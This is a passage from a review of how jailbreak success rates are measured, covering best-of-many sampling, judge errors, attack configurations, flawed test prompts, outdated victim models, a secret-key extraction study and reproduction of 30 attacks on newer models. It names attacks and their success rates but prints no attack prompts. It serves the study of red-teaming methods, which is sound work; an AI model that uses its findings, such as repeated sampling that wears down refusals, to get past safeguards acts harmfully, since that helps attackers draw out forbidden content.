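The main example of incoherence comes from the 2023 paper that introduced the Generation Exploitation attack. It reported a success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG. For GCG, the researchers took one response per base prompt, at the end of the attack's search. For their own attack, they took eight responses per prompt under each of 49 generation settings, or 392 in total. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge marked that one. The 89% is therefore close to the share of prompts for which at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while the 31% is the share for which a single response succeeds.

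If each response to a prompt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* responses is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392, this is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98. A prompt that works once in a hundred tries is almost certain to count as a success, although the attack is no better. GCG might still be the weaker attack, but we can't tell from these two figures. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 tries as well, using the candidate prompts it produces during its search.

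They also reran the experiment to test whether the generation settings themselves mattered. On the 13B model, the success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under almost every setting, but the rate for the best of 49 responses rose as the output became more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success on many prompts, but raised it from practically zero to a small chance on others.

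Suppose two models are tested on 100 prompts. The first always gives a harmful answer to one prompt and refuses the rest. The second has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer to each prompt on each try. With one try per prompt, both have an expected success rate of 1%. With 392 tries per prompt, the first model's rate is still 1%, but the second's is about 98%.

Repeating the same prompt is a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B Chat 160 unmodified base prompts, 50 times each, at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response counted as a success. The prompts came from a study by Chu and colleagues, which compared 17 attacks with about 50 tries per prompt. The best of those attacks reached 88% on the same model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a paper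 that counts the best of many tries should still show that its attack beats repetition.

Some of that 83% is probably judging error. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2 7B Chat 50 AdvBench requests 100 times each, at a common default randomness setting. The classifier from the Generation Exploitation paper, which Chouldechova and colleagues had also used, found at least one success for 80% of the requests. A search for refusal phrases gave 100%, and a newer chat model acting as judge gave 50%. One author read responses and put the figure at about 42%, by an informal standard. Even 42% is a large increase, since none of the three judges had found a success when the model answered each request once, so a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

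Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often defined attack success rate ambiguously and that the accompanying code often left out the calculation. For example, some papers use "Top-1" to mean the share of prompts on which at least one version of an attack works, while others use it to mean the success rate of the single best version. If two versions each work on a different half of the prompts, the first definition gives 100% and the second gives 50%.

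*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter rule, counting a prompt only if every try succeeds, so the success rate falls as the number of tries rises. If each try independently has a 50% chance of success, five tries give a success rate of 97% under the at-least-one rule and 3% under the every-try rule. The at-least-one rule suits an attacker who can retry freely and recognize a good answer, while the every-try rule is better for studying how reliably an attack works.

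Papers could also report success rates for several numbers of tries. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) calls the rate after *N* tries ASR@*N* and estimates it for large *N* from a few tries per prompt. That would help readers compare attacks tested with different numbers of tries. But the formula above holds only if the tries are independent, and many attacks use each response to choose the next prompt.

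An equal number of tries doesn't mean equal effort. Beyer and colleagues note that some attacks use a lot of computation to find one good prompt, while others send many prompts that each take little, and that a provider may notice a stream of near-identical requests. Nguyen and colleagues showed how much the number of responses allowed can matter when they compared two attacks on Vicuna 7B. At first, an attack that rewrites requests had a success rate of 64%, against 32% for one that uses fictional scenarios. When they limited both to five responses per request, the fictional attack led 66% to 16%. The new limit also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

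### The best configuration and all the others

Most attacks have settings, such as the template or the number of rounds, and papers usually lead with the best result. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran PAIR in nine configurations and bijection learning, an encoding attack, in 36, using 100 HarmBench requests. The last column of the table gives the share of requests on which at least one configuration worked.

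| Attack and victim | Best configuration | Mean | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 69% | 40% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3 0.6B | 75% | 52% | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral 7B | 81% | 16% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 7% | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 3% | 43% |

A headline success rate of 81% for bijection learning on Mistral 7B would be five times what a typical configuration achieved, but lower than what an attacker could reach by trying all 36 configurations. Across the five cases, the combined rate was 18 to 33 percentage points higher than the best single configuration's rate.

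Maple and colleagues conclude that different configurations break different requests. Their figures probably overstate this effect, because the combined rate also rises with the number of tries. Running the best configuration 36 times might have broken some of the same additional requests. The models they attacked were small and open, because testing every configuration on a leading commercial model would have been expensive.

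They consider the objection that the best configuration's success rate is the right one to report, because it shows what an attacker can do. They accept that this rate is useful, but it isn't the upper limit, because an attacker can combine configurations. They propose publishing the best, mean and combined rates together. This takes little extra work for a team that has already run several configurations to choose its best.

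### Test requests that break no rule

A measurement can be invalid before anyone runs an attack if the base prompts don't represent the requests that matter. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts, ten in each of 16 categories, to violate the usage policies of major providers. Without any attack, models complied with between 31% (Llama 2 7B Chat) and 52% (Vicuna 7B) of the prompts. In some categories, the share reached 80% to 94%.

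Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the prompts were harmless, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Chu and colleagues had reported that attacks succeeded most often on prompts about political activities, at over 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues consider this conclusion misleading. They checked the ten prompts in that category against the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying with one would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly permitted. Several asked whether the model *could* do something, such as help to build a lobbying tool, so a model could say yes without doing anything forbidden.

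Their check covers ten prompts from one collection, so it doesn't establish how common the fault is. The fault probably isn't unique to that collection, since Beyer and colleagues found ambiguous requests in AdvBench too, including questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries.

Success rates are also hard to compare across categories, because nobody has calibrated the prompts. A model may appear weaker on adult content than on hate speech only because the adult-content prompts are milder. The comparison would make sense if both sets reflected what people ask a deployed product, but benchmark designers usually write their own prompts.

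### How a judge's mistakes change the result

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. When each prompt gets one response, the expected success rate is:

E(ASR) = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two equally vulnerable models, both with *a* = 0.5. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models but makes different mistakes on each.

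| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | True rate | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Model B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Model B appears 14 percentage points more vulnerable, entirely because of the judge. Using the same judge for both models doesn't prevent this, and neither does checking that its overall accuracy is the same on both. If researchers know both error rates for each model, they can rearrange the formula and recover the true rate:

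*a* = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

They need human labels for each victim and each attack to do so, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak papers rarely report them.

Judges make different mistakes on different models. In the paper behind the random-search attack, two kinds of judge often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual way of answering safely for compliance. A rule-based judge in the same paper gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a chat model acting as judge gave 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

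Beyer and colleagues looked for such differences on a larger scale, running ten attacks against 25 models and having two popular judges mark about 5.3 million responses. One judge was the HarmBench classifier and the other came from StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark with a stricter standard. The stricter judge consistently gave lower success rates. The gap varied, reaching 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models, so the choice of judge could change rankings. The gap varied even among four models derived from the same version of Mistral 7B.

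Beyer and colleagues also found a comparison whose conclusion depended on the choice of judge. OpenAI had tested its o1 model and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 StrongREJECT prompts. According to an automated judge, o1 responded safely to about 88% and Claude to about 79%, a gap that would rarely arise by chance (p ≈ 0.004). According to human labels, the figures were 92% and 90%, a gap that could easily arise by chance (p ≈ 0.38). Relative to the human labels, the automated judge had underrated Claude more than o1. Beyer and colleagues add that OpenAI's wider conclusions were still sound, because the company had also tested the models on larger internal datasets.

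### From refusals to useful answers

Judges also disagree because researchers mean different things by success. Early papers counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024) found that existing judges greatly overstated success compared with human readers. It traced part of the problem to the attacks, which tended to make the victim model comply but also made it less capable, so its answers were poor. The paper's own judge gives a refusal zero and scores any other answer by how specific and convincing it is.

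*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measured the loss of capability directly. The researchers made a model refuse questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and then jailbroke it. The tax is the fraction of the model's original accuracy that is lost after the jailbreak. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the tax is 25%. The advantage is that nobody has to judge harmfulness. But Huang, Zhang and colleagues object in *JailMeter* (2026) that mathematics may be a poor stand-in for the requests that worry developers.

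Huang and colleagues propose counting an attack as successful only if the model understands the harmful request and answers it completely. They combined 60 harmful questions with 11 attacks, collected GPT-4o mini's responses, discarded those with refusal phrases, and labelled 330 of the rest by hand. Only 73 of these, or 22%, met this standard. They then tested eight judging methods from earlier attack papers and benchmarks. The last column of the table is calculated from their published precision and recall.

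| Judging method | Accuracy | Real successes found | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard filter (I-FSJ) | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| StrongREJECT | 81% | 26% | 8% |
| HarmBench, prompted chat model | 80% | 81% | 34% |
| CodeAttack's judge | 75% | 73% | 35% |
| HarmBench, trained classifier | 80% | 85% | 35% |
| PastTense's judge | 69% | 75% | 42% |
| JailbreakRadar | 29% | 99% | 92% |

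The eighth method, a simple question to a chat model, was 71% accurate but also found none of the real successes. Accuracy is a poor guide here, because a judge that marked every answer a failure would score 78%. JailbreakRadar's judge would give a success rate of 92% when the true rate is 22%. Part of that difference arises because its definition of success includes partial help. The errors would also look smaller in a full experiment, where many responses are plain refusals that any judge can recognize.

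Huang and colleagues' judge, JailMeter, extracts the parts of an answer that are relevant to the request, then judges those parts. It was 97% accurate on the 330 responses. But its designers also chose the responses and the labelling standard, so a test by outside researchers matters more.

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran such a test on six judges, using the same 330 responses and 400 others that people had labelled. Five of the judges need a chat model, and Mu gave them all the same one. JADES, which breaks a request into smaller questions and scores each, came first on both sets, with 95% and 92% accuracy. StrongREJECT came second and the HarmBench classifier third, so JailMeter lost its lead on its own dataset. JADES had a similar advantage on the other set, which its designers had introduced, but it also came first on JailMeter's.

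StrongREJECT was 81% accurate when Huang and colleagues ran it on GPT-4o mini, and 93% accurate on the same responses when Mu later ran it on a recent Qwen model. The change of chat model probably accounts for much of the improvement, though other settings also differed. A paper that states only that it "used StrongREJECT" has therefore not identified its judge.

Mu's results suggest that a good judge can agree with people on more than 90% of answers. An attack that makes many tries would still benefit from the judge's mistakes, since even JADES wrongly marked 3.9% of the failures among the 330 responses as successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also found that judges did little better than chance when the attack or victim model differed from those on which developers had validated them, so high agreement may not carry over to new conditions.

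### When the ranking of attacks changes

Most comparisons are meant to rank attacks, so a judge that was equally strict with all of them would do limited harm. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether changing the judge changes the rankings. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B Chat, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using 50 AdvBench requests. They judged the responses with a search for refusal phrases, the classifier from the Generation Exploitation paper, and a Qwen3 model given StrongREJECT's scoring instructions. These are the mean success rates across the three attacked models, for five of the attacks and for all eight.

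| Attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96% | 63% | 3% |
| PAIR | 91% | 46% | 21% |
| GCG | 66% | 21% | 27% |
| Fictional scenarios | 66% | 0% | 37% |
| Persuasion | 62% | 7% | 53% |
| Mean of all eight | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranks first under two of the judges and last under the third. The researchers read the 50 Vicuna answers selected for the classifier and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. But the classifier labeled none of the fictional attack's cases as successes, while the Qwen3 judge labeled more than a third as successes, so the classifier is not simply more lenient.

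The experiment shows that conclusions can depend on the judge, but it doesn't establish the true ranking. Nobody had checked the Qwen3 judge against human labels in this setting, and two of the attacks used the same model during their search. The attacks also had different numbers of tries, and the researchers ran the full experiment only once.

### Findings that need no rate

Red teaming often doesn't need a success rate, because testers may be looking for an example of a failure, or for a kind of failure that nobody had anticipated. Chouldechova and colleagues agree, and exclude such work from their criticism. If a tester gets a product to give a usable answer to a forbidden request, the developer has learned something important whether the method works on 5% or 95% of requests. The counterexamples that Schwinn and colleagues value and the demonstrations against live products that Rando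 and colleagues accept are both work of this kind. But the criticism still applies to papers that claim their attack is stronger than earlier ones, or that one model is safer than another.

Beyer and colleagues record other replies to the criticism. Small prompt sets make research affordable and are enough to reveal large effects. Image generation advanced quickly even though researchers criticized its standard metrics, so imperfect measurement need not stop progress. These are good reasons to keep running modest experiments, but a large effect is not necessarily real. The translation attack's success rate differed by 93 percentage points between two judges, and reading the answers revealed much of the reason.

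For papers that do compare rates, Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations:

- State what the experiment measures, for example by specifying a probabilistic threat model.
- Define the quantities precisely, and make sure that comparing them would support the intended claim.
- Check that complying with each base prompt would actually meet the success criterion.
- Report the judge's performance separately for each victim and attack, and correct for its errors where they differ much.

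The last recommendation requires human labels, but not necessarily many. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defence. This check would expose a gross failure like the one with translated requests, but would only roughly estimate the error rates.

Readers can seldom fix a flawed comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments because the available records were not detailed enough to reanalyze. If a team keeps every response, others can apply a better judge or a different counting rule, even after the provider has retired the model.

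## Which models attack papers test, and how old they are

The dispute over old victim models depends partly on how common they are, and nobody seems to have published a full count. The best partial count comes from the 30 published attacks that Fang and colleagues reproduced, naming a victim model for each. Nineteen targeted GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, and nine targeted the older GPT-4. The attacks date from October 2023 to December 2025. GPT-4o was still the usual victim at the end of that period, months after OpenAI had released GPT-5.

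### The victims of 30 published attacks

Jailbreak papers often report results for several models, so Fang and colleagues chose one from each paper, normally the newest GPT-family model in the main results table. The table below counts their choices by the date of the attack.

| Victim | Oct 2023 to Dec 2024 | Jan to Jul 2025 | Aug to Dec 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7 | 2 | 10 | 19 |
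| GPT-4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 12 | 6 | 12 | 30 |

GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Three of the attacks date from that month, so they may have appeared before GPT-5 or too soon after it to be tested on it. The other nine came later, but none has a GPT-5 model as its listed victim. Eight have GPT-4o and one has GPT-4.1.

The latest entry in Fang and colleagues' list, from December 2025, reports a success rate of 87% on GPT-4o. The list doesn't give the version. The first version, from May 13, 2024, was about 19 months old by then. OpenAI later released other versions under the same name, including one in November 2024 that was about 13 months old.

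The 12 models attacked in papers from August 2025 onwards had a median age of about 17 months, counted from each model's first version. The oldest was GPT-4, at 29 months, and the youngest was GPT-4.1, at seven.

GPT-4o was no longer a hard target by August 2025. One attack on the list had reported a 100% success rate against it in October 2024. The ten attacks on it from August 2025 onwards reported rates between 73% and 100%, which could not show that any of them was stronger than every earlier attack.

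Fang and colleagues included only papers with results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, so the list is not a random sample of jailbreak papers. Researchers who kept using those prompt sets may also have been more likely to keep attacking older models, which would make the field look more dated than it is. The list also leaves out white-box attacks, so the absence of Llama 2 and Vicuna from the tally is no evidence of how often researchers attack them.

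Four papers appear twice because each contributed two variants of an attack. Counting each paper once leaves 26, of which 16 attack GPT-4o and eight attack GPT-4, so the proportions barely change.

The dates are those of each paper's first version, but researchers sometimes add models in later versions. One attack dated December 2023 targets GPT-4o, which was released five months later. Some models may therefore have been older when the results appeared than these dates suggest.

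The tally also lists only one victim model per paper, so it leaves out others the researchers may have tested, such as a newer Claude or Gemini model in the same table or a newer GPT model in an appendix. It shows only that, for the papers on this list, the newest OpenAI model in the main results was usually GPT-4o, even in late 2025.

### Victim lists since October 2025

*Imperceptible Jailbreaking Against Large Language Models* (Gao, Li and colleagues, October 2025) attacked four open models: Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B Chat, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Its comparison includes an earlier attack that had already reached a 100% success rate on Vicuna, Llama 2 and Mistral. The new attack reached 98% to 100% on those models and 80% on Llama 3.1, for which the paper lists no earlier result. The paper was presenting a new form of attack and did not need a higher success rate, so familiar models were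 a reasonable control. But only the Llama 3.1 result is evidence that the new attack works on a model that earlier attacks in the comparison had not already broken.

*Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025), from the same month, mainly attacked GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model that OpenAI had released two months earlier. It also tested the attack on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4 was by then more than two and a half years old, so the paper's targets included both recent and outdated models.

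A year later, researchers were still attacking small open models. In *Diagnose Before You Refine*, Tan, Hsu and colleagues (October 2026) attacked five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all from 2023 or 2024, and three small commercial models. The table shows their results on 100 AdvBench requests, with ten queries to the victim model per request. TAP, an automated attack from 2023, was the strongest of the three older attacks they ran for comparison.

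| Victim | TAP | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2 7B | 73% | 91% |
| GLM-4 9B | 78% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 83% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 67% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62% | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15% | 19% |

The headline success rate in the abstract, 89.8%, is an average across the five open models and two prompt sets. As the abstract states, it excludes the commercial models. On the AdvBench requests, the average was 84% for the open models and 54% for the commercial ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 was by far the hardest target. The new attack succeeded on only 31% of requests to it, even with 40 queries per request. The attack's lead of four percentage points over TAP on that model could easily be chance, because the test used only 100 requests.

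Haiku 5.5 was a current model, but a low-tier one. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested "relatively lightweight" commercial models and no flagships. Their results show that a new attack can look very strong on old open models and much weaker on a current commercial one. The results don't show whether age, training or filters caused the gap, because the models differed in all three.

*For Research Purpose Only* (He and Li, November 2026) is the clearest counterexample. It mainly attacked GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its success rate on these models averaged 80.7%. An attack paper can therefore test large commercial models and still report a high success rate.

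He and Li describe the three as frontier models, but at least two were no longer the newest in their model families by then. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 5 on June 30 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 on July 9, according to *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026). He and Li used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a coding assistant, so they were working with a newer Claude model than the one they attacked. After disclosing the attack to the companies, they ran a follow-up test on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a practical way to keep a paper current without repeating every experiment.

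At least one of these four papers, by Tan and colleagues, tested its attack against filters, using a single victim model, Qwen2.5 7B. The attack's success rate was 86% against a filter that looks for unnatural text. Against Llama Guard, an open model that classifies harmful text, it was 47% when Llama Guard checked prompts and 28% when it checked answers. The researchers applied the filters to prompts and answers that the attack had already selected, so the attack could not adapt to them.

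They also built a filter from Jev, a model that scores answers, and it cut the attack's success rate to 1%. But the attack itself used Jev to choose its answers, stopping when one scored 0.7 or more. The filter blocked anything that scored 0.5 or more, so it was almost certain to block the attack's successes. The filter also cut the success rates of the three older attacks to between 1% and 4%, which is better evidence that it works.

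The four papers show that in late 2026 some researchers were still attacking small models from 2023 and 2024, while others were attacking much stronger ones. Four papers are too few to show a trend.

### Old victims in benchmarks and reviews

Studies that compare attacks also use older open models. Nguyen and colleagues included Llama 2 and Vicuna in their comparison of judges, published in October 2026, but they had little need to attack current models.

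*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), from the same month, covers seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. With no attack, Mistral 7B answered 46% of requests in a way that the judge rated harmful or partly harmful. None of the other six models exceeded 4%, so Mistral raises any average across the seven.

Older models can also influence a benchmark's design. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* tested possible settings for each attack on Gemma 2 9B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 7B, and kept the ones that succeeded most often. If newer models have different weaknesses, a benchmark built this way may underestimate how vulnerable they are to the same attacks.

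Larger reviews of the literature don't count which models were attacked. In *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) screened 271 candidate studies and methods and catalogued 116 jailbreak attacks. Their catalogue records details such as the attacker's access, the number of conversational turns and whether code is public, but it describes the target only in general terms, for example as a conversational model. They also note that several attacks on models' planning and reasoning had only limited testing against defences.

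Mia and colleagues asked which earlier findings still hold for modern language models. In their own experiments, they tested defences on Qwen3.5 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, so their results provide little evidence about large commercial systems.

*SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) addresses the question more directly. It compares 28 benchmarks, frameworks and surveys, partly by which models they cover, and reports that many cover only a few. It warns that their findings may be out of date, because an attack that once worked may fail on a newer model in the same family. But most of the 28 works are not attack papers, so the comparison cannot show how often papers that introduce an attack test it on an old model.

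A census of tested models would need to record exactly which models each paper tested and when, but many papers on language model security leave this information out.

### Unclear versions and stand-in models

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 72 papers centred on language models they found at eight leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 38 studied the security or safety of the models themselves, which includes jailbreaking. The other 34 used them for tasks such as finding software bugs. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine common problems and discussed their disagreements.

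The most common problem was an unclear model version. 53 papers described the model too vaguely to identify it, and nine more did so for part of their work, for a total of 62 out of 72 (86%). A precise description would include the dated version of a commercial model, or the exact copy and numerical precision of an open one. None of the 62 papers discussed the omission.

Evertz and colleagues also looked for what they call the surrogate fallacy, in which researchers test one model and draw conclusions about others without enough evidence. For example, researchers might test a small open model and then make claims about large commercial ones. Evertz and colleagues found the fallacy throughout 14 papers and in parts of 19 more, and considered it likely in one other, making 34 in total (47%). Authors discussed the problem in only five of these papers.

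These figures support the complaint that researchers draw overly broad conclusions from models that are convenient to attack, but they don't show that jailbreak papers are especially bad. Papers on the security and safety of language models had about 20% of the nine problems on average, while the averages for other topics ranged from 15% to 28%. The review covers only papers accepted by major conferences, and many jailbreak papers appear first as preprints.

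In a case study, Evertz and colleagues tested how much a model's version matters. They gave a model a secret key, told it to keep the key confidential, and made 1,000 attempts to extract it with 16 types of attack. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.6% of attempts and the January 2024 version in 16.1%, a gap far too large to be chance. A paper that named the model it attacked only as "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could have reported either figure.

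In this case the newer version was the weaker one, so a later version isn't always harder to attack. The three versions of GPT-4o revealed the key in 1.0%, 0.1% and 0.2% of attempts. These rates differ by less than one percentage point, but GPT-4o is the model that appears most often on Fang and colleagues' list.

Open models varied too. To save memory, researchers often compress them by storing the weights at lower precision. Evertz and colleagues tested 4-bit copies of Llama 2 7B from two popular sources. One revealed the key in 4% of attempts and the other in 30%, compared with 6% and 11% without compression. The name "Llama 2 7B" is therefore not enough to identify the model that was attacked.

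The experiment tested whether a model would keep a secret, not whether it would refuse a harmful request. Developers train refusal separately, so the gaps between versions could be larger or smaller in an ordinary jailbreak experiment.

### How other fields compare

Researchers have measured the age of tested models more thoroughly in fields that use language models than in jailbreak research. None of the three studies below sampled jailbreak papers, and each measured something different.

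The largest study, *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), covers 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning. It measures how far each paper's models were behind the most capable model available to the public when they were tested. Its main scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score and sets GPT-5 at 150.

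The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers that could be scored. By comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 7.9 points below Claude Opus 4.5, which is one major version and one tier above it. The gap grew by about four points a year. A paper can have a large gap because the researchers tested an old model or because they chose a cheaper version of a current one, such as GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o was available.

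The size of the gap is uncertain, even with so many papers, because Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the testing dates. Only 18% of the papers they examined in full text stated when testing took place. For the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. If the estimated dates are too late, the models will look further behind than they were. But researchers who report their dates may choose better models, in which case the smaller figure would be unrepresentative.

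The index measures capability, and a model's capability does not determine how well it resists jailbreaks. Gringras and Salahshoor also did not rerun the old tests on newer models. They warn that distance from the frontier "is not distance from truth", meaning that conclusions drawn from an old model may still hold for new ones. They found that about half of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested. Evertz and colleagues found similar overreach in security papers.

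Iacono audited 40 papers and other records from July 2025 to July 2026, measuring how long the newest model each one named had been out when the work appeared. The median was 281 days overall, 395 for journal articles and 56 for preprints. In 35 of the 40, at least one tested model family had a public successor by the time the work appeared. Only seven identified a model precisely, and only three clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor.

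Iacono chose the 40 records for variety, not at random, and coded them with help from a chatbot but no other person. The audit therefore can't show how common old models are in any field, but it does show that a recent preprint may contain old evidence. In three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026, the newest models were between 455 and 722 days old.

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, give the best picture of change over time. They collected 11,628 PubMed records. For the 5,775 that named a suitable model in the title or abstract, they calculated the lag between the newest named model's release and the paper's publication. The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about 18 months) in the second quarter of 2026.

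Some of that increase is automatic, because a discontinued model gets three months older every quarter. If medical researchers had kept to their 2023 mix of model families, the mean lag would have reached 10.9 quarters. They avoided a little over half of that hypothetical increase by moving to newer families.

The medical study also separated the effect of slow publishing from the effect of model choice. Randomised trials tested models with a median age of 21 months, compared with three months for preprints. But 62% of the trials tested a discontinued model family, compared with 16% of the preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials and preprints tested models of about the same age. Only 22 trials were in that group, so slow publishing may still have had some effect.

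The attacks on Fang and colleagues' list are dated by their first versions, so preprints are the closest comparison. The median for victims from August 2025 onwards is about 17 months, far above the two or three months for preprints in Iacono's audit and the medical study. Part of the difference comes from the method. Those two studies took the newest model that a paper named, whoever made it, while Fang and colleagues looked mainly for GPT models in a single table. Under the broader rule, some of the victims in the same attack papers would probably be newer.

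## Whether reported success rates hold on newer models

Fang and colleagues tested whether they could reproduce the published success rates of their 30 attacks on the original victim models, and whether the attacks worked about as well on newer models. Nearly all the attacks had GPT-4o or GPT-4 as the listed victim. The rates mostly held up on the original victims but fell sharply on some newer models.

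### Repeating an attack on the same victim

To repeat so many attacks, Fang and colleagues built Jailbreak Foundry, a system in which AI agents turn a jailbreak paper into working code. A planning agent extracts the method from the paper and a coding agent writes the program. An auditing agent then compares the program with the plan line by line and sends it back if anything important differs. The process took 28 minutes per attack on average. The agents could consult the original researchers' code for 22 of the attacks but had only the paper for the other eight.

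The team ran each rebuilt attack with the base prompts, target model and attack settings from its paper. They used the paper's own judge where they could and GPT-4o otherwise. On average, the reproduced success rate was 0.26 percentage points higher than the published one. Individual results ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it, with an average absolute difference of 5.7 points. Eighteen of the 30 results were within five points of the published rate.

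If authors had routinely published their luckiest run, most repeats would have produced lower success rates. That did not happen, which is evidence against the idea that authors simply inflate the success rates they report.

The average is slightly inflated, though, because Fang and colleagues checked only the attacks that did badly. When a rebuilt attack fell more than ten points short of its published rate, they had another agent look for the fault and repair it, but they made no equivalent check when an attack did suspiciously well. The repairs covered six attacks and roughly halved their average shortfall, from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without them, the overall average would have been one or two points below the published rates, which is still close. The attack that exceeded its published rate by 20 points retried more reliably than the original, so it was not quite the same attack.

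The team rebuilt five attacks with and without the original code. The average success rate was 86% with the code and 67% without it, compared with the 77% reported in the papers. One attack's success rate was 49 percentage points lower when the agents had only the paper. A team that gets a low rate working from a paper alone may therefore have found a gap in the description rather than an exaggerated result.

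A success rate can also be repeatable but wrong, because a judge that mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones inflates both the original result and the reproduction. Huang and colleagues reduced this problem by rerunning 11 attacks under their own strict standard, which requires a complete answer to the original request. Some attacks scored far below their originally reported rates. The researchers found that these attacks tended to change the meaning of a request when rewriting it, so the model complied with a different request. The rerun also used different target models, so the stricter standard probably explains only part of the drop.

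These two results are compatible. Most published rates seem to accurately report what the papers measured, but some papers counted an attack as successful even when it didn't produce a useful harmful answer.

GPT-4's scheduled retirement may prevent anyone from repeating all of these checks.

### Thirty attacks on ten victims

Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, with AdvBench as the only prompt set and GPT-4o as the only judge. The table shows the mean success rate for five of those models, in order of release.

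| Victim | Released | Mean success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 74.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | April 2025 | 71.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | August 2025 | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 29.5% |

The 30 published success rates average 84%. That is almost three times the attacks' success rate on GPT-5.1 and about nine times their rate on GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model from OpenAI.

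Researchers usually publish an attack because it worked on the model they chose, so its success rate is likely to fall somewhat on any other model, old or new. But this can't explain much of the drop. The 30 attacks had an average success rate above 70% on both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen3 14B, though neither was the listed victim of any of them.

The prompt set may explain some of the drop in success rates. AdvBench has been public since 2023, and developers may have trained newer models to refuse its requests in particular. Filters around GPT-5.1 may also have blocked some attacks.

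A model's age is a poor guide to how hard it is to attack. Qwen3 14B came out almost a year after GPT-4o and was about as easy to break. GPT-OSS-120B is three months older than GPT-5.1, but the mean success rate against it was less than a third as high. The other five models attacked were Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3 8B, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The averages that Fang and colleagues give for groups of attacks imply a combined mean success rate of between 50% and 66% against these five, so as a group they were easier to break than GPT-5.1 and harder than GPT-4o.

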